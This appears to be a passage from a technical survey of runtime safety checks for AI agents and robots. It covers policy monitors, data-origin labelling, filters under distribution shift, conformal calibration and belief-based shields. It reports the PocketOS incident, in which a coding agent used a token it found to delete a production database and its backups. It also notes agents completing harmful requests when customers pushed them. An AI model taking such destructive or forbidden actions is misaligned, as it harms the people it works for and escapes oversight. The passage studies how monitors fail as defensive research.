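Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written policies. They used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and added 34 in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. A language model played the customers.

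Over all 199 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policies in 77.4% of runs by itself and GPT-5 in 83.7%. With Agent-C, both did so in 100%. On the ordinary tasks, the agents also completed more of them. These are percentages, and a run counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy:

| Model and tasks | Policy followed without Agent-C | Completed without Agent-C | Completed with Agent-C |
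|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 | 38.0 | 42.8 |

Part of the improvement comes from the scoring, since an agent that solves a task but breaks a rule gets no credit. But *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also found that blocking forbidden calls can raise the success rate as well as safety, because some of those calls would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to finish.

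The unprotected models did much worse when customers pushed them to break the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in only 4 of the 17 retail tasks of this kind and completed the harmful request in 5. GPT-5 completed about 4% of the harmful retail requests. With Agent-C, neither model completed any harmful requests. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may break fewer rules without help, but Agent-C's guarantee doesn't depend on which model proposes the calls.

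For open models, Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with two other safeguards. AgentSpec lets developers write rules that consist of a trigger, a condition and a response, but its rules can't refer to the data behind the tools. DynaGuard uses a second language model to judge whether each call follows a policy written in English. These are the percentages for ordinary tasks with the model Qwen3-32B:

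| Safeguard | Retail: policy followed | Retail: completed | Airline: policy followed | Airline: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |
| DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 |
| AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| Agent-C | 100.0 | 53.3 | 100.0 | 35.8 |

DynaGuard made the agent follow the policy more often, but the agent then completed far fewer retail tasks. The agent completed slightly more airline tasks with AgentSpec than with Agent-C, though AgentSpec allowed violations in a fifth of them. The comparison may be a little unfair to AgentSpec, because Agent-C's developers wrote AgentSpec's rules. Tasks took 44% longer with Agent-C than with no safeguard (480 seconds per task against 333), and slightly longer still with DynaGuard.

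Newer systems keep the same basic design. *VIGIL* (2026) also checks each decision by querying a solver once about the whole trace. If the solver finds a contradiction, *VIGIL* uses the solver's explanation of it to identify the call that broke the rule.

### When the rule is wrong or missing

The 100% figure means that every run followed the rules somebody wrote, and any agent would score 100% if the list of rules were empty. Agent-C executes only calls that pass those rules, so a score of 100% is expected from the proof, and the experiment mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

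Translating a policy into a formula is harder than it looks, even for experts. The retailer's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues' formula for this rule accepts the original method or any method whose name contains the text "gift_card", so it would allow a refund to another customer's gift card unless another rule or the refund tool rejects it.

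A formula can also be too strict. The authentication rule above mentions only the email lookup, so used alone it would block a customer who gave a name and postcode, which the policy also accepts. Rules that aren't tailored to the task have the same problem on a larger scale. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded agent runs against rules about the order of actions. Its generic rules raised an alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs, according to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026).

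Language models can help write the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into Agent-C's templates, and an agent scored the same with these rules as with the handwritten ones, although the model's version included some unnecessary checks. A benchmark of 115 tasks can reveal only the mistakes that those tasks trigger, so somebody still has to compare the formulas with what the company meant.

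### When an action takes another route

A rule covers only the actions its terms describe. Schneider points out that "no sending after reading" works only if the definition of sending includes every way a program can send, some of which may be deep inside the system.

Rules about tool calls are easier to write when an agent has a fixed set of tools. If a retail agent can act only through fifteen tools, a developer can write rules for each one. The possible actions of a coding agent with a command line can't be listed this way, because a single command can run a script that reads files, deletes them or contacts a server. A rule that checks the text of the command may miss a forbidden action inside the script.

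Permitted calls can also have serious effects that the rule's author didn't know about. Jer Crane runs PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, he writes that in April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the company's production database and all its volume-level backups, with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent was Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6.

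According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, the agent had run into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it had found, and the company hadn't realised the token allowed deletions. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. PocketOS eventually recovered its data. Afterwards the agent listed the safety rules it had violated, but The Verge advises caution about details that come from the chatbot.

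The agent's instructions didn't prevent the deletion. A monitor could have prevented it, but only with a rule that covered this kind of call to Railway, and someone who thought the token was harmless would have had little reason to write that rule. A token with narrower permissions would have been more reliable, because Railway's servers would have rejected the deletion however the agent requested it.

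Another remedy is to block whatever the rules don't explicitly allow. The developer Lambert built an assistant that treats every tool as able to change data unless the tool's description marks it as read-only (*Ensuring proper AI security controls*, 2026). The software holds each call to a tool without that mark until the user confirms it, then executes exactly the call that the user saw. A new tool that Lambert forgets to label therefore requires confirmation.

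Lambert writes that this sort of control would have stopped the PocketOS deletion. That is true if the agent could reach Railway only through tools that the software controls. For a coding agent, the command line would count as a tool that can change data, so the user would have to confirm every command, including hundreds of harmless ones, and might soon stop reading them.

Even a correct rule can rely on outdated facts. Agent-C reads the owner of an order just before the call and assumes that no other program changes the data in the meantime. If two agents work on the same account, their calls can each pass the check but break the rule together. For example, two refunds may each be within the remaining balance but exceed it when combined. To prevent this, the database has to lock the record until the call is complete.

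### When the retries run out

The error call that Agent-C issues after its last retry keeps the trace within the rules, so it doesn't weaken the guarantee. But the agent makes no progress when this happens, and an agent that proposes the same forbidden call at every step may never finish the task. On the airline tasks, the best agent in the comparison completed fewer than half.

Doing nothing is usually a safe fallback for a chat assistant, but it is less safe halfway through a procedure. If an agent cancels a customer's old flight and the check then blocks every attempt to book the new one, the customer is left without a flight even though the trace contains no forbidden call. A developer can avoid this by offering one tool that makes both changes or neither, or by using an edit automaton that holds back the cancellation until the booking has passed the check.

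### Rules about where data came from

Some rules depend on where the data in a call came from. An assistant may email a report to an address that its user typed, but not to one that appeared in a stranger's message. The two calls can look alike, and the order of calls doesn't distinguish them either, so the monitor has to track the origin of each piece of data.

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, does this by separating the plan from the data. One language model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program. Another extracts information from emails and web pages but can't call tools. As the program runs, the software records the origin of every value and checks these records against the rules before each tool call. Text in an email can therefore change a value but can't add a step to the plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026) combines CaMeL with rules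 about order and verifies the program before it runs. It can also check liveness properties because it has the whole plan in advance, which a monitor that checks one action at a time doesn't.

Coding agents rarely have a complete plan at the start, so *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) tracks the origin of data as the agent works. Suppose an agent is allowed to read a confidential inventory and to upload a status report to an outside site. It uploads the report, copies the inventory over the report file, and then runs the upload command again. The same command that was safe the first time would now leak the inventory.

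Tether, the system that Sistla and colleagues built, attaches a label to every file and to the agent's own working memory. With two labels, "public" and "sensitive", the main rules are simple:

- When the agent reads a file, its memory takes the stricter of the two labels.
- When the agent writes to a file, the file takes the stricter of its own label and the label of the agent's memory.
- When the agent copies a file, the copy takes the label of the original (or that of the destination folder, if that is stricter).
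- The agent may upload only public files.

In the example, copying the inventory turns the report into a sensitive file, so Tether blocks the second upload. The label would follow the data through any number of copies. But the label on the agent's memory can only become stricter, so once the agent has read one sensitive file, Tether treats everything the agent writes as sensitive, even text unrelated to that file.

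Tether finds out what a command does by running it on a disposable copy of the file system and recording every request it makes to the operating system. A gateway holds the command's network requests. If the rules permit everything the command did, Tether makes the changes permanent and forwards the network requests. Otherwise it discards them. Tether is an edit automaton like the one in the apple market, and it solves the problem of scripts with hidden effects, at least on the agent's own machine.

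The records show which files a program read and wrote, but not what it did with the data in between. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the data as having moved from the first to the second. As Schneider noted, a monitor cannot enforce secrecy exactly, so it has to enforce a stricter rule that guarantees secrecy but causes some false alarms.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether with one set of rules on recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether blocked every harmful run in which it could trace all the actions, and it wrongly blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs in one benchmark and 5.0% in the other. The rules are written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so a developer can prove that the rules together guarantee a broader requirement, such as no network access after reading a sensitive file. This catches rules that don't achieve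 what the developer intended, but it doesn't catch the omission of a requirement that nobody thought of.

Labels are only as reliable as the record of where the data came from. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* warns that rules about history often depend on text that outsiders can write. A rule that allows payments only to accounts named in an earlier invoice offers little protection if anyone can send the company an invoice. The rule needs to refer to something outsiders can't change, such as a list of approved suppliers.

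Tether could not assess some harmful runs. It can detect and block an agent's contact with a remote database or background service, but it can't follow the data once it gets there. At the gateway, it could have held the call that deleted PocketOS's data, but it could not have determined what the call would do at Railway. Other harmful actions don't move data anywhere it shouldn't go. For example, an agent that saves a report with the wrong total breaks no rule about files, networks or the order of calls.

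## What the guarantee is worth when conditions change

A sound check keeps the system safe however the agent chooses its actions. Filters therefore seem to protect against *distribution shift*, which is any difference between the situations in which a system was built or calibrated and those in which it now operates. A neural network may choose strange actions in an unfamiliar situation, but they should do no harm if a check has to approve every action.

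The full argument has four premises:

1. Every action passes the check before it takes effect.
2. The check is right about what the action will do.
3. The check receives the true state.
4. A permitted action always exists.

If all four premises hold at every step, the earlier induction shows that the system stays safe whatever the agent chooses. A change in conditions can therefore break the guarantee only by making one of the premises false.

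### Limits that hold for any input

If software clips a motor's torque to between −1 and 1, the command stays in that range whether the camera shows a familiar kitchen, a snowstorm or an image designed to deceive the robot. A grammar likewise keeps every finished tool call well-formed, whatever the user types. These limits apply only to the action itself, so checking them doesn't require predicting effects or measuring the robot's surroundings, and a sensible range or grammar always allows at least one action. The guarantee can fail only if a command bypasses the check, for example because a second program can also send commands to the motor.

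Designers usually limit a number to achieve some other goal. A torque limit may be there to keep a robot arm from hurting anyone, but a torque that is harmless with an empty gripper may be dangerous when the gripper holds a knife. The torque still stays within the limit, but the limit may no longer serve its purpose. A limit on consequences, such as "never hit the wall", is only as good as the model of the world it relies on.

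### Where the shift comes from

The environment can change. A road gets wet, fog dims a camera, or a shop starts accepting a payment method that its rules don't mention. Such changes threaten the check's model and its measurements. Some of them are harmless, since a check that allows for the strongest possible gust of wind is still right when strong gusts become more frequent. (Some shields likewise don't need to know how probable each transition is.)

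The policy can also change, because a company replaces its model or trains it further. With a sound check, this affects only how well the agent performs, but a check that is right only most of the time may let through more unsafe actions than before. Suppose a check wrongly passes one in a thousand of the old policy's proposals. A new policy trained for higher reward may propose those actions far more often, because unsafe shortcuts often bring high reward and the check doesn't block these ones.

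Finally, the filter itself can cause a shift by pushing a robot off its intended path and into states it would never have reached otherwise. The filter may work well in those states even if the policy can't choose sensible actions there.

### What happened to filtered robots

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed this problem in *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They added a filter called AEGIS to an existing model. A second model names the one object in the scene that the robot is most likely to hit. Software locates that object with depth cameras and encloses it in an ellipsoid, and a control barrier function keeps the gripper out of the ellipsoid.

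The robot often avoided the obstacle and then failed to finish its task. The filter had driven it into unfamiliar positions, such as heights rare in the training data, where the policy could behave erratically and fail to steer back to the goal. Hu and colleagues call this "safety-induced distribution shift". They didn't measure how many failures it caused. On the longest tasks, the filter lowered the success rate from 54.3% to 46.3% when the gripper could move freely, but raised it from 35.8% to 43.8% when the gripper couldn't rotate. Across all tasks, the filter raised the success rate, partly because the unfiltered robot often knocked objects over and then couldn't reach its target.

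The same experiments test the second and third premises. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the software identifies the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose the object and the gripper. In 1,600 simulated runs, the filter raised the share of runs without any collision from 17.1% to 68.9% with full movement, and from 18.7% to 77.9% without rotation. Collisions still occurred in 31.1% and 22.1% of the filtered runs, respectively. Hu and colleagues attribute them mainly to perception errors, in which the software picked the wrong object, misplaced it or underestimated its size. Parts of the arm other than the gripper also hit things, because the filter didn't constrain them.

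In the run that Hu and colleagues plotted, the barrier function stayed positive throughout. But the function measures the distance to the estimated ellipsoid, so it would also stay positive if the robot hit an object that the cameras had missed.

Römer and colleagues, whose filter brakes along the policy's own path, measured how pushing a robot off that path affects task completion. They simulated three manipulation tasks with a ball moving across the table. Using the same controller throughout, the robot completed 70% of the runs with no filter, 69% with the braking filter and 4% with a barrier-function filter. Their policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs aren't unusual when the braking filter slows the robot down.

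When a stationary obstacle makes a detour necessary, the designer can prepare the policy for it. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, replaced some of the usual demonstrations with ones that complete the task along other routes, such as a curve or a path further to the left. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of states in the ordinary demonstrations, $p_\nu$ the distribution in the varied ones, and $p_S$ the distribution that the filtered robot encounters. If $D$ is the total difference between two distributions and $m$ is the share of varied demonstrations, then

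$$D\big((1-m)p_0 + m\,p_\nu,\ p_S\big) \le (1-m)\,D(p_0, p_S) + m\,D(p_\nu, p_S).$$

So if the varied demonstrations resemble the filtered robot's experience more than the ordinary ones do, adding any share of them brings the training data closer to what the robot will encounter. The proof assumes $p_S$ is fixed, although retraining the policy changes it. On a real robot arm with obstacles, the method raised the rate of safe success from 0% for the original policies to as much as 90%. It gives the robot a better chance of finishing after the filter intervenes, but doesn't make the filter safer.

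### The price of a worst-case margin

A designer who can bound the error in the model or the measurements can make the check cover the worst case within those bounds. For example, Römer and colleagues' software computes everywhere a person's hand could be by the time the robot arm has stopped, and treats that whole region as occupied.

The car example shows why this is necessary. Suppose the car's sensor reports 12 m to the wall when the true distance is 11 m. The check works correctly but uses the wrong distance, so it permits braking at 2.85 m/s², which would be right for 12 m. Even if the car brakes fully from the next step on, it hits the wall at about 3 m/s.

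To guard against such errors, the check can subtract the largest possible error from every reading. These are the permitted commands for a reading of 12 m:

| Largest distance error (m) | Permitted braking (m/s²) | Share of the original range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.85 to 5 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3.36 to 5 | 76% |
| 1 | 3.89 to 5 | 51% |
| 1.5 | 4.44 to 5 | 26% |
| 2 | 5 only | 0% |

If the error can be up to 2 m, only full braking passes. If it can be larger, no command passes and the fourth premise fails, even though the car may be able to stop. Adding a margin to protect the second and third premises therefore makes the fourth harder to satisfy. The car has to begin braking earlier, while some commands are still permitted.

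Errors in the model work similarly. If the state's real rate of change can differ from the model's $f(s,a)$ by at most $\epsilon$, a barrier function needs the stricter condition

$$\nabla h(s)\cdot f(s,a) \ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(s)\big) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla h(s)\|,$$

where the last term covers an error that lowers $h$ as fast as possible. Suppose the car's real braking can fall short of the command by 0.5 m/s². With $\alpha(h) = h$, the limit at the start moves from −4 to −4.5. On the boundary of the safe set it moves from −5 to −5.5, which the brakes can't deliver. Tightening the condition is therefore not enough. The designer also has to shrink the safe set from $d \ge v^2/10$ to $d \ge v^2/9$, the distance in which the car can stop at 4.5 m/s².

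A worst-case margin keeps the guarantee hard, but only for errors within the bound.

### Learned checks and what they see

Many robots work in places too varied to model by hand, so some designers train a neural network to check the robot's actions. That network can itself be wrong in conditions its training data didn't cover.

Perception is a weak point even under familiar conditions. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares learned filters given the true positions of obstacles with filters given only camera images and a written rule. Both kinds reduced collisions in 50 test scenes per task. With the true positions, the robot completed more tasks and had no more collisions than with images. With images, collision rates stayed high on a grabbing task and a wiping task. The third premise is thus hard to satisfy whenever a camera supplies the state.

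### Conformal calibration

When nobody can state a worst-case error, an engineer can measure typical errors instead. *Conformal calibration* turns such measurements into a margin with a stated risk. Suppose an engineer runs 99 braking tests and records how far each prediction was off. The next error should exceed the margin with a probability of at most 5%. For $n$ scores and a risk of $\delta$, the method sorts the scores and uses the $q$-th smallest, where

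$$q = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.95 \rceil = 95.$$

The 95th smallest of the 99 errors becomes the margin. If the next error arises in the same way as those 99, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all 100 are sorted from smallest to largest. It exceeds the margin only if its rank is 96 or more, which has a 5 in 100 chance.

The method needs no assumption about the shape of the errors or the quality of the model, since a poor model gets a wider margin. But guaranteeing a small risk takes a lot of data. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 tests, and it applies to each prediction, so the risk adds up over a run.

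The 5% is also an average over the sets of tests that the engineer might have run. For one set of 99 tests, the real risk could easily be 3% or 8%.

The counting argument depends on *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely. Independent tests under the same conditions satisfy this. If the engineer tests on dry roads and the car then drives in the rain, the new error is no longer equally likely to take each rank. If the errors follow a bell curve around zero and rain doubles their spread, 33% of errors in the rain will exceed the margin that only 5% of dry-road errors exceeded.

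*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) shows how poorly a calibrated alarm can perform when conditions change. An existing method, SAFE, reads a robot policy's internal activations and raises an alarm when a run seems likely to fail. Its alarm threshold is set by conformal calibration on familiar scenes. In tests on a real robot with new objects, clutter and different lighting, SAFE had an F1 score of 0.41 with one policy. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught.) Always predicting failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed.

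Rajaprakash and colleagues then added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data. This raised the score to 0.54, still below the constant alarm's. With another policy, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, while the constant alarm scored 0.77. The scores average over nine alarm settings, some of which raise very few alarms, so a well-chosen setting could do better. The remedy also requires the designer to guess what kind of shift will occur.

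### Margins that adapt

An adaptive version adjusts the margin while the system runs. Let $\Gamma_t$ be the margin at step $t$, and let $e_t$ be 1 if the latest error exceeded it and 0 otherwise. A simple rule is

$$\Gamma_{t+1} = \Gamma_t + \eta\,(e_t - \delta).$$

With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\eta = 10$ cm, the margin grows by 9.5 cm after each miss and shrinks by 0.5 cm after each success. One miss therefore cancels 19 successes, so if the margin stays within some bounds, the share of misses must approach 1 in 20, however the environment changes.

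This method does not require exchangeability, but its guarantee is much weaker. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods respond to misses only after they happen and bound only the long-run average miss rate. In 1,000 steps the rule may allow about 50 misses, which could all come just after the car reaches an icy stretch, and the car may hit something on the first one.

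*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand et al., 2025) describes a learned shield with an adaptive margin. The shield estimates properties such as friction and mass as it runs. It draws several actions from the policy and predicts the next state for each. In the simplest case, it then subtracts $2\Gamma_t$ from the predicted distance to the nearest hazard, allowing $\Gamma_t$ for the error in the robot's position and $\Gamma_t$ for the error in the hazard's. An action with a predicted clearance of 30 cm passes if $\Gamma_t$ is 5 cm but not if it is 20 cm.

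If none of the drawn actions passes, the shield executes the one with the best score. This may be the most sensible choice, but the action has failed the check, so the first premise no longer holds. The paper's bound on the long-run rate of violations is therefore $\delta + \bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$, where $\bar\epsilon$ accounts for steps without a safe action. With the 2% miss rate that Kwon and colleagues used and an $\bar\epsilon$ of 5%, the bound is 6.9%. Nobody knows $\bar\epsilon$ in advance, and the theorem allows it to be as high as 1.

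Kwon and colleagues trained agents with friction, mass and other physical parameters between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested them with more obstacles and with parameters from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5. The shield, combined with a training method that discourages risky actions, kept a good balance between reward and violations. But the tests were simulations just outside the training range, and Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if users trust the probabilities under more extreme conditions.

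### Capping how far a new policy can move

Conformal calibration is particularly difficult for a new policy, because the engineer has no data on its behaviour and may not want to let it act in order to collect some. Prinster and colleagues start by noting that developers create this kind of shift themselves. They know exactly how likely the old and new policies are to choose each action, even though they don't know what will happen as a result.

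Their method needs a safe policy $\pi_0$ whose average risk is acceptable, and a new policy $\pi_1$ that performs better but may be dangerous. It combines them by capping the ratio of their probabilities at a number $\beta$:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid s) = \frac{\min\big(\pi_1(a \mid s),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid s)\big)}{\psi},$$

where $\psi$ rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are two actions, A and B. The safe policy chooses them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the new policy with 0.2 and 0.8. The ratio of new to safe is 0.22 for A and 8 for B. With a cap of 2, A keeps its 0.2, since the cap would allow 1.8. B falls from 0.8 to $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$. After rescaling, each has a probability of one half. If B violates a limit 20% of the time and A never does, different caps give these results:

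| Cap $\beta$ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Risk of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 4 | 33% | 67% | 13.3% |
| 8 | 20% | 80% | 16% |

The lowest cap reproduces the safe policy, and the highest reproduces the new policy. The cap applies before rescaling, so the final ratio can exceed the cap. For example, with a cap of 2, B ends up five times as likely as under the safe policy.

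In reality nobody knows that B is risky 20% of the time, so the method has to find the right cap from the safe policy's records. Say these contain 1,000 actions: 900 times A, without a violation, and 100 times B, with 20 violations. To estimate the risk under a cap of 2, the software gives each record a weight equal to the capped policy's probability divided by the safe policy's. Each A counts $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$ times and each B counts $0.5/0.1 = 5$ times. As a precaution, the software adds one imaginary violation with the largest weight, 5. The estimated risk is

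$$\frac{20 \times 5 + 5}{900 \times 0.56 + 100 \times 5 + 5} = \frac{105}{1005} \approx 10.4\%$$

(using the exact weight for A). If the operator tolerates a 10% risk, a cap of 2 is slightly too high. The highest acceptable cap is about 1.83, which gives B a probability of 47.8% and a true risk of 9.6%.

Prinster and colleagues start from the lowest cap, raise it step by step, and stop at the first cap that fails, even if a higher one would pass. The order matters because an engineer who estimated the risk of many policies and picked the boldest one that looked safe would tend to pick one whose risk the data happened to understate.

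Their theorem then bounds the expected loss of the capped policy by

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B - \alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\alpha$ is the operator's tolerance, $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen cap would change, in relative terms, if one calibration record were different. With a tolerance of 10%, a largest loss of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.02, the bound is 11.8%. The theorem requires exact weights, which become intractable over several rounds of improvement. The experiments used approximations, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them.

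The agent can sample from the capped policy by rejection sampling, drawing an action from the new policy and accepting it with probability $\min(1, \beta\pi_0/\pi_1)$. With a cap of 1.83, it always accepts A and accepts B 23% of the time, so it needs 2.6 draws on average. When the cap is low, drawing from the safe policy instead takes fewer draws. Rejection sampling avoids computing $\psi$, which would be impossible when the actions are long texts.

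### A capped ratio is not a clipped action

Prinster and colleagues say they "clip" the likelihood ratio, but this has a very different effect from clipping an action. Clipping an action changes a motor command of 1.3 to 1 before it reaches the motor. Capping the ratio only changes how often the agent chooses each action. With a cap of 1.83, action B is just as dangerous, and the agent still takes it almost half the time.

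Capping therefore can't enforce a hard constraint, but it can preserve one, because an action with zero probability under both policies keeps zero probability under any cap. An operator could mask forbidden actions in both policies and use the cap to control the remaining risk.

### Three experiments

The first experiment tests the underlying calibration theory and doesn't involve a policy cap. Prinster and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions from a collection of nearly 5,000. Another model had split the answers into individual claims, and each claim had a confidence score. The method deleted claims that scored below a threshold, which it had to set so that the average share of false claims among those left stayed under a target.

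This is difficult because deleting claims can raise the share that are false. If an answer makes three claims and only the most confident one is false, deleting the other two raises the false share from a third to 100%. Earlier conformal methods assumed that a stricter threshold never increases the error. Over 25 random splits of the data, the new method met all 20 targets between 0.5% and 10%, and it kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, often many more.

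In the second experiment, an agent chose which data to collect for training a prediction model. It preferred records the model was uncertain about, and the researchers had made many of those off limits. They used three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending, with 48 initial records and ten rounds of selection. The cap kept the agent's rate of forbidden choices to the 20% target. On some datasets, the resulting model was also more accurate than without the cap.

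The third experiment is closest to a language-model agent. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial version of protein design, where some sequences are infeasible. The researchers trained it further on its own results for 20 rounds. Without a cap, the share of infeasible proposals soon rose above 80%. The cap controlled this share, and with tolerances above 60% the search found slightly better sequences than without a cap, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. A tolerance of 60% is reasonable when a failure wastes only one attempt, but far too high for a robot near people.

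### Expected risk in a world that stays the same

The method controls expected risk, averaged over situations and over possible calibration data, so the violations may still be concentrated among a few users. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that such a guarantee is better suited to deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population than to deciding whether a particular action is safe.

The guarantee also assumes a stationary environment. The weights correct only for the change from the safe policy to the capped one. Suppose the records come from summer and B is a fast turn. In winter, B might cause a violation 60% of the time, and the same cap of 1.83 would then lead to a risk of 29%. The safe policy's own risk would also triple, to 6%. Prinster and colleagues advise recalibrating when the situations change, and suggest statistical tests that monitor incoming data for this. Those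 tests need some data from the new conditions before they can detect the change, and the agent keeps acting in the meantime.

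## When the permitted set depends on a state the agent cannot see

Switching on a light is harmless in clean air, but if there is a gas leak, a spark from the switch can cause an explosion. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses this as an example of an action that is safe in most situations but not all. Suppose a robot in a dark cellar has to turn on the light. Its check may correctly allow the action in clean air and forbid it when there is a gas leak, but the robot doesn't know whether there is a leak.

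A hard guarantee then allows only actions that are safe in every situation the robot can't rule out. Let $B$ be the set of states that are still possible. If an action isn't truly safe in one of them, even an agent with perfect knowledge could not be sure of staying safe after taking it there. Every permitted action must therefore lie in the intersection

$$\bigcap_{s \in B} \mathbb{A}_s(s).$$

In the cellar, this excludes the light switch, however unlikely a leak is.

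The car with the inaccurate distance sensor was an easy case of the same problem. The wall could be anywhere from 11 to 13 m away, but any braking hard enough for 11 m is also hard enough for 13 m. The intersection of the permitted sets was therefore the permitted set for a wall 11 m away.

### When no action is safe in every case

Other hidden states require opposite actions. Suppose a boat is drifting down a river towards a fork, and one of the two branches ends in a waterfall. The crew can moor at the bank now, but the current at the fork will be too strong for the boat to stop. If they reach the fork without knowing which branch has the waterfall, no action is safe in both cases, so the intersection of the permitted sets is empty.

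The boat also shows that the intersection isn't a sufficient test. Before the fork, drifting on is safe in both cases, because a crew that knew where the waterfall was would take the other branch. Drifting is therefore in the intersection, but it leads to a place where the intersection is empty. The test has to account for what the agent will know later.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) built a shield from such an intersection in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. They tested it on a simulated robot standing in for an aircraft that follows a taxiway's centreline by camera. A neural network classified each image as one of 15 combinations of position and heading. Conformal calibration converted the network's output into a set of states meant to contain the true one with a chosen probability, and the shield allowed only actions acceptable in every state of the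 set.

With a target of 95%, the aircraft was more likely to complete its run than with a shield that relied on the network's single best guess. With targets of 99% and 99.5%, it was less likely, because the sets grew so large that no action was acceptable in all their states, and the aircraft got stuck. The shield also has the weakness the boat illustrates, because the safety property it aims for assumes perfect perception after the current action.

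### Keeping track of what is still possible

The standard model for such problems is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It has finite sets of states and actions, a reward for each action, and a distribution over starting states. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. Instead of the state, the agent receives an observation $z$, which occurs in state $s$ with probability $O(z \mid s)$.

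An agent that knew all these numbers could calculate its *belief*, the probability of each state given everything it has done and observed. The *belief support* is the set of states whose probability is above zero. After action $a$ and observation $z$, the support $B$ becomes

$$B' = \{s' : P(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B, \text{ and } O(z \mid s') > 0\}.$$

A state stays on the list if the agent could have reached it and made this observation there. To update the list, the agent only needs to know which probabilities are zero.

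For the cellar, let C mean clean air and G mean gas. The robot can flip the switch, which lights the room in C and causes an explosion in G. It can test the air with a gas sensor, which doesn't change the air. Gas always triggers the sensor, and clean air occasionally triggers it too, perhaps because of paint fumes. The robot can also open the window for a minute, which may or may not clear any gas. At the start, both C and G are possible.

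| Support before | Action | Observation | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| {C, G} | Sniff | Alarm | {C, G} |
| {C, G} | Sniff | No alarm | {C} |
| {C, G} | Open the window | Nothing new | {C, G} |
| {C} | Flip the switch | Light | {lit room} |

In the second row, sniffing could leave the robot in either C or G. But the sensor always sounds an alarm in gas, so $O(\text{no alarm} \mid G) = 0$ and the robot can rule out G. Flipping the switch is now safe in every remaining state. After an alarm, the robot can open the window and sniff again.

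### Why looking first permits more

Removing states from the support may add permitted actions but never removes any. In *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) explain that the states that can follow from a subset of the support are always among those that can follow from the full support. An action that is safe for every state in $B$ is therefore also safe for every state in any subset of $B$. In *A General Approach for Synthesis of Supervisors for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, Yin and Lafortune state the same property for monitors that enable and disable events.

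An action that gathers information without changing the state therefore never reduces the agent's later options and often adds to them. But the action must also pass the check. Striking a match would reveal whether there is gas in the cellar, but it is as dangerous as flipping the switch.

Junges and colleagues use a maze in which three short passages lead south from a long corridor, one from each end and one from the middle. The goal is at the bottom of the middle passage, and the other two end in traps. Halfway down, all three look the same, and a robot that could be in any of them must not go south. Going north is safe in all three and takes it to the corridor, where the ends and the middle look different. Once it has found the middle passage and gone halfway down again, its camera shows the same view as before, but going south is now permitted. The permitted set depends on the whole history,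 which the support summarises.

Information can also go out of date. If a leak may start at any time, the model needs a transition from C to G. After a minute of waiting, the support grows from {C} back to {C, G}, so the robot has to sniff again before it uses the switch.

The same applies to tool calls. An assistant may have to delete a folder without knowing whether a backup exists. A read-only call that lists the backups can make the deletion permitted. If other people can delete backups too, the result is reliable only for a short time.

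### A shield for hidden states

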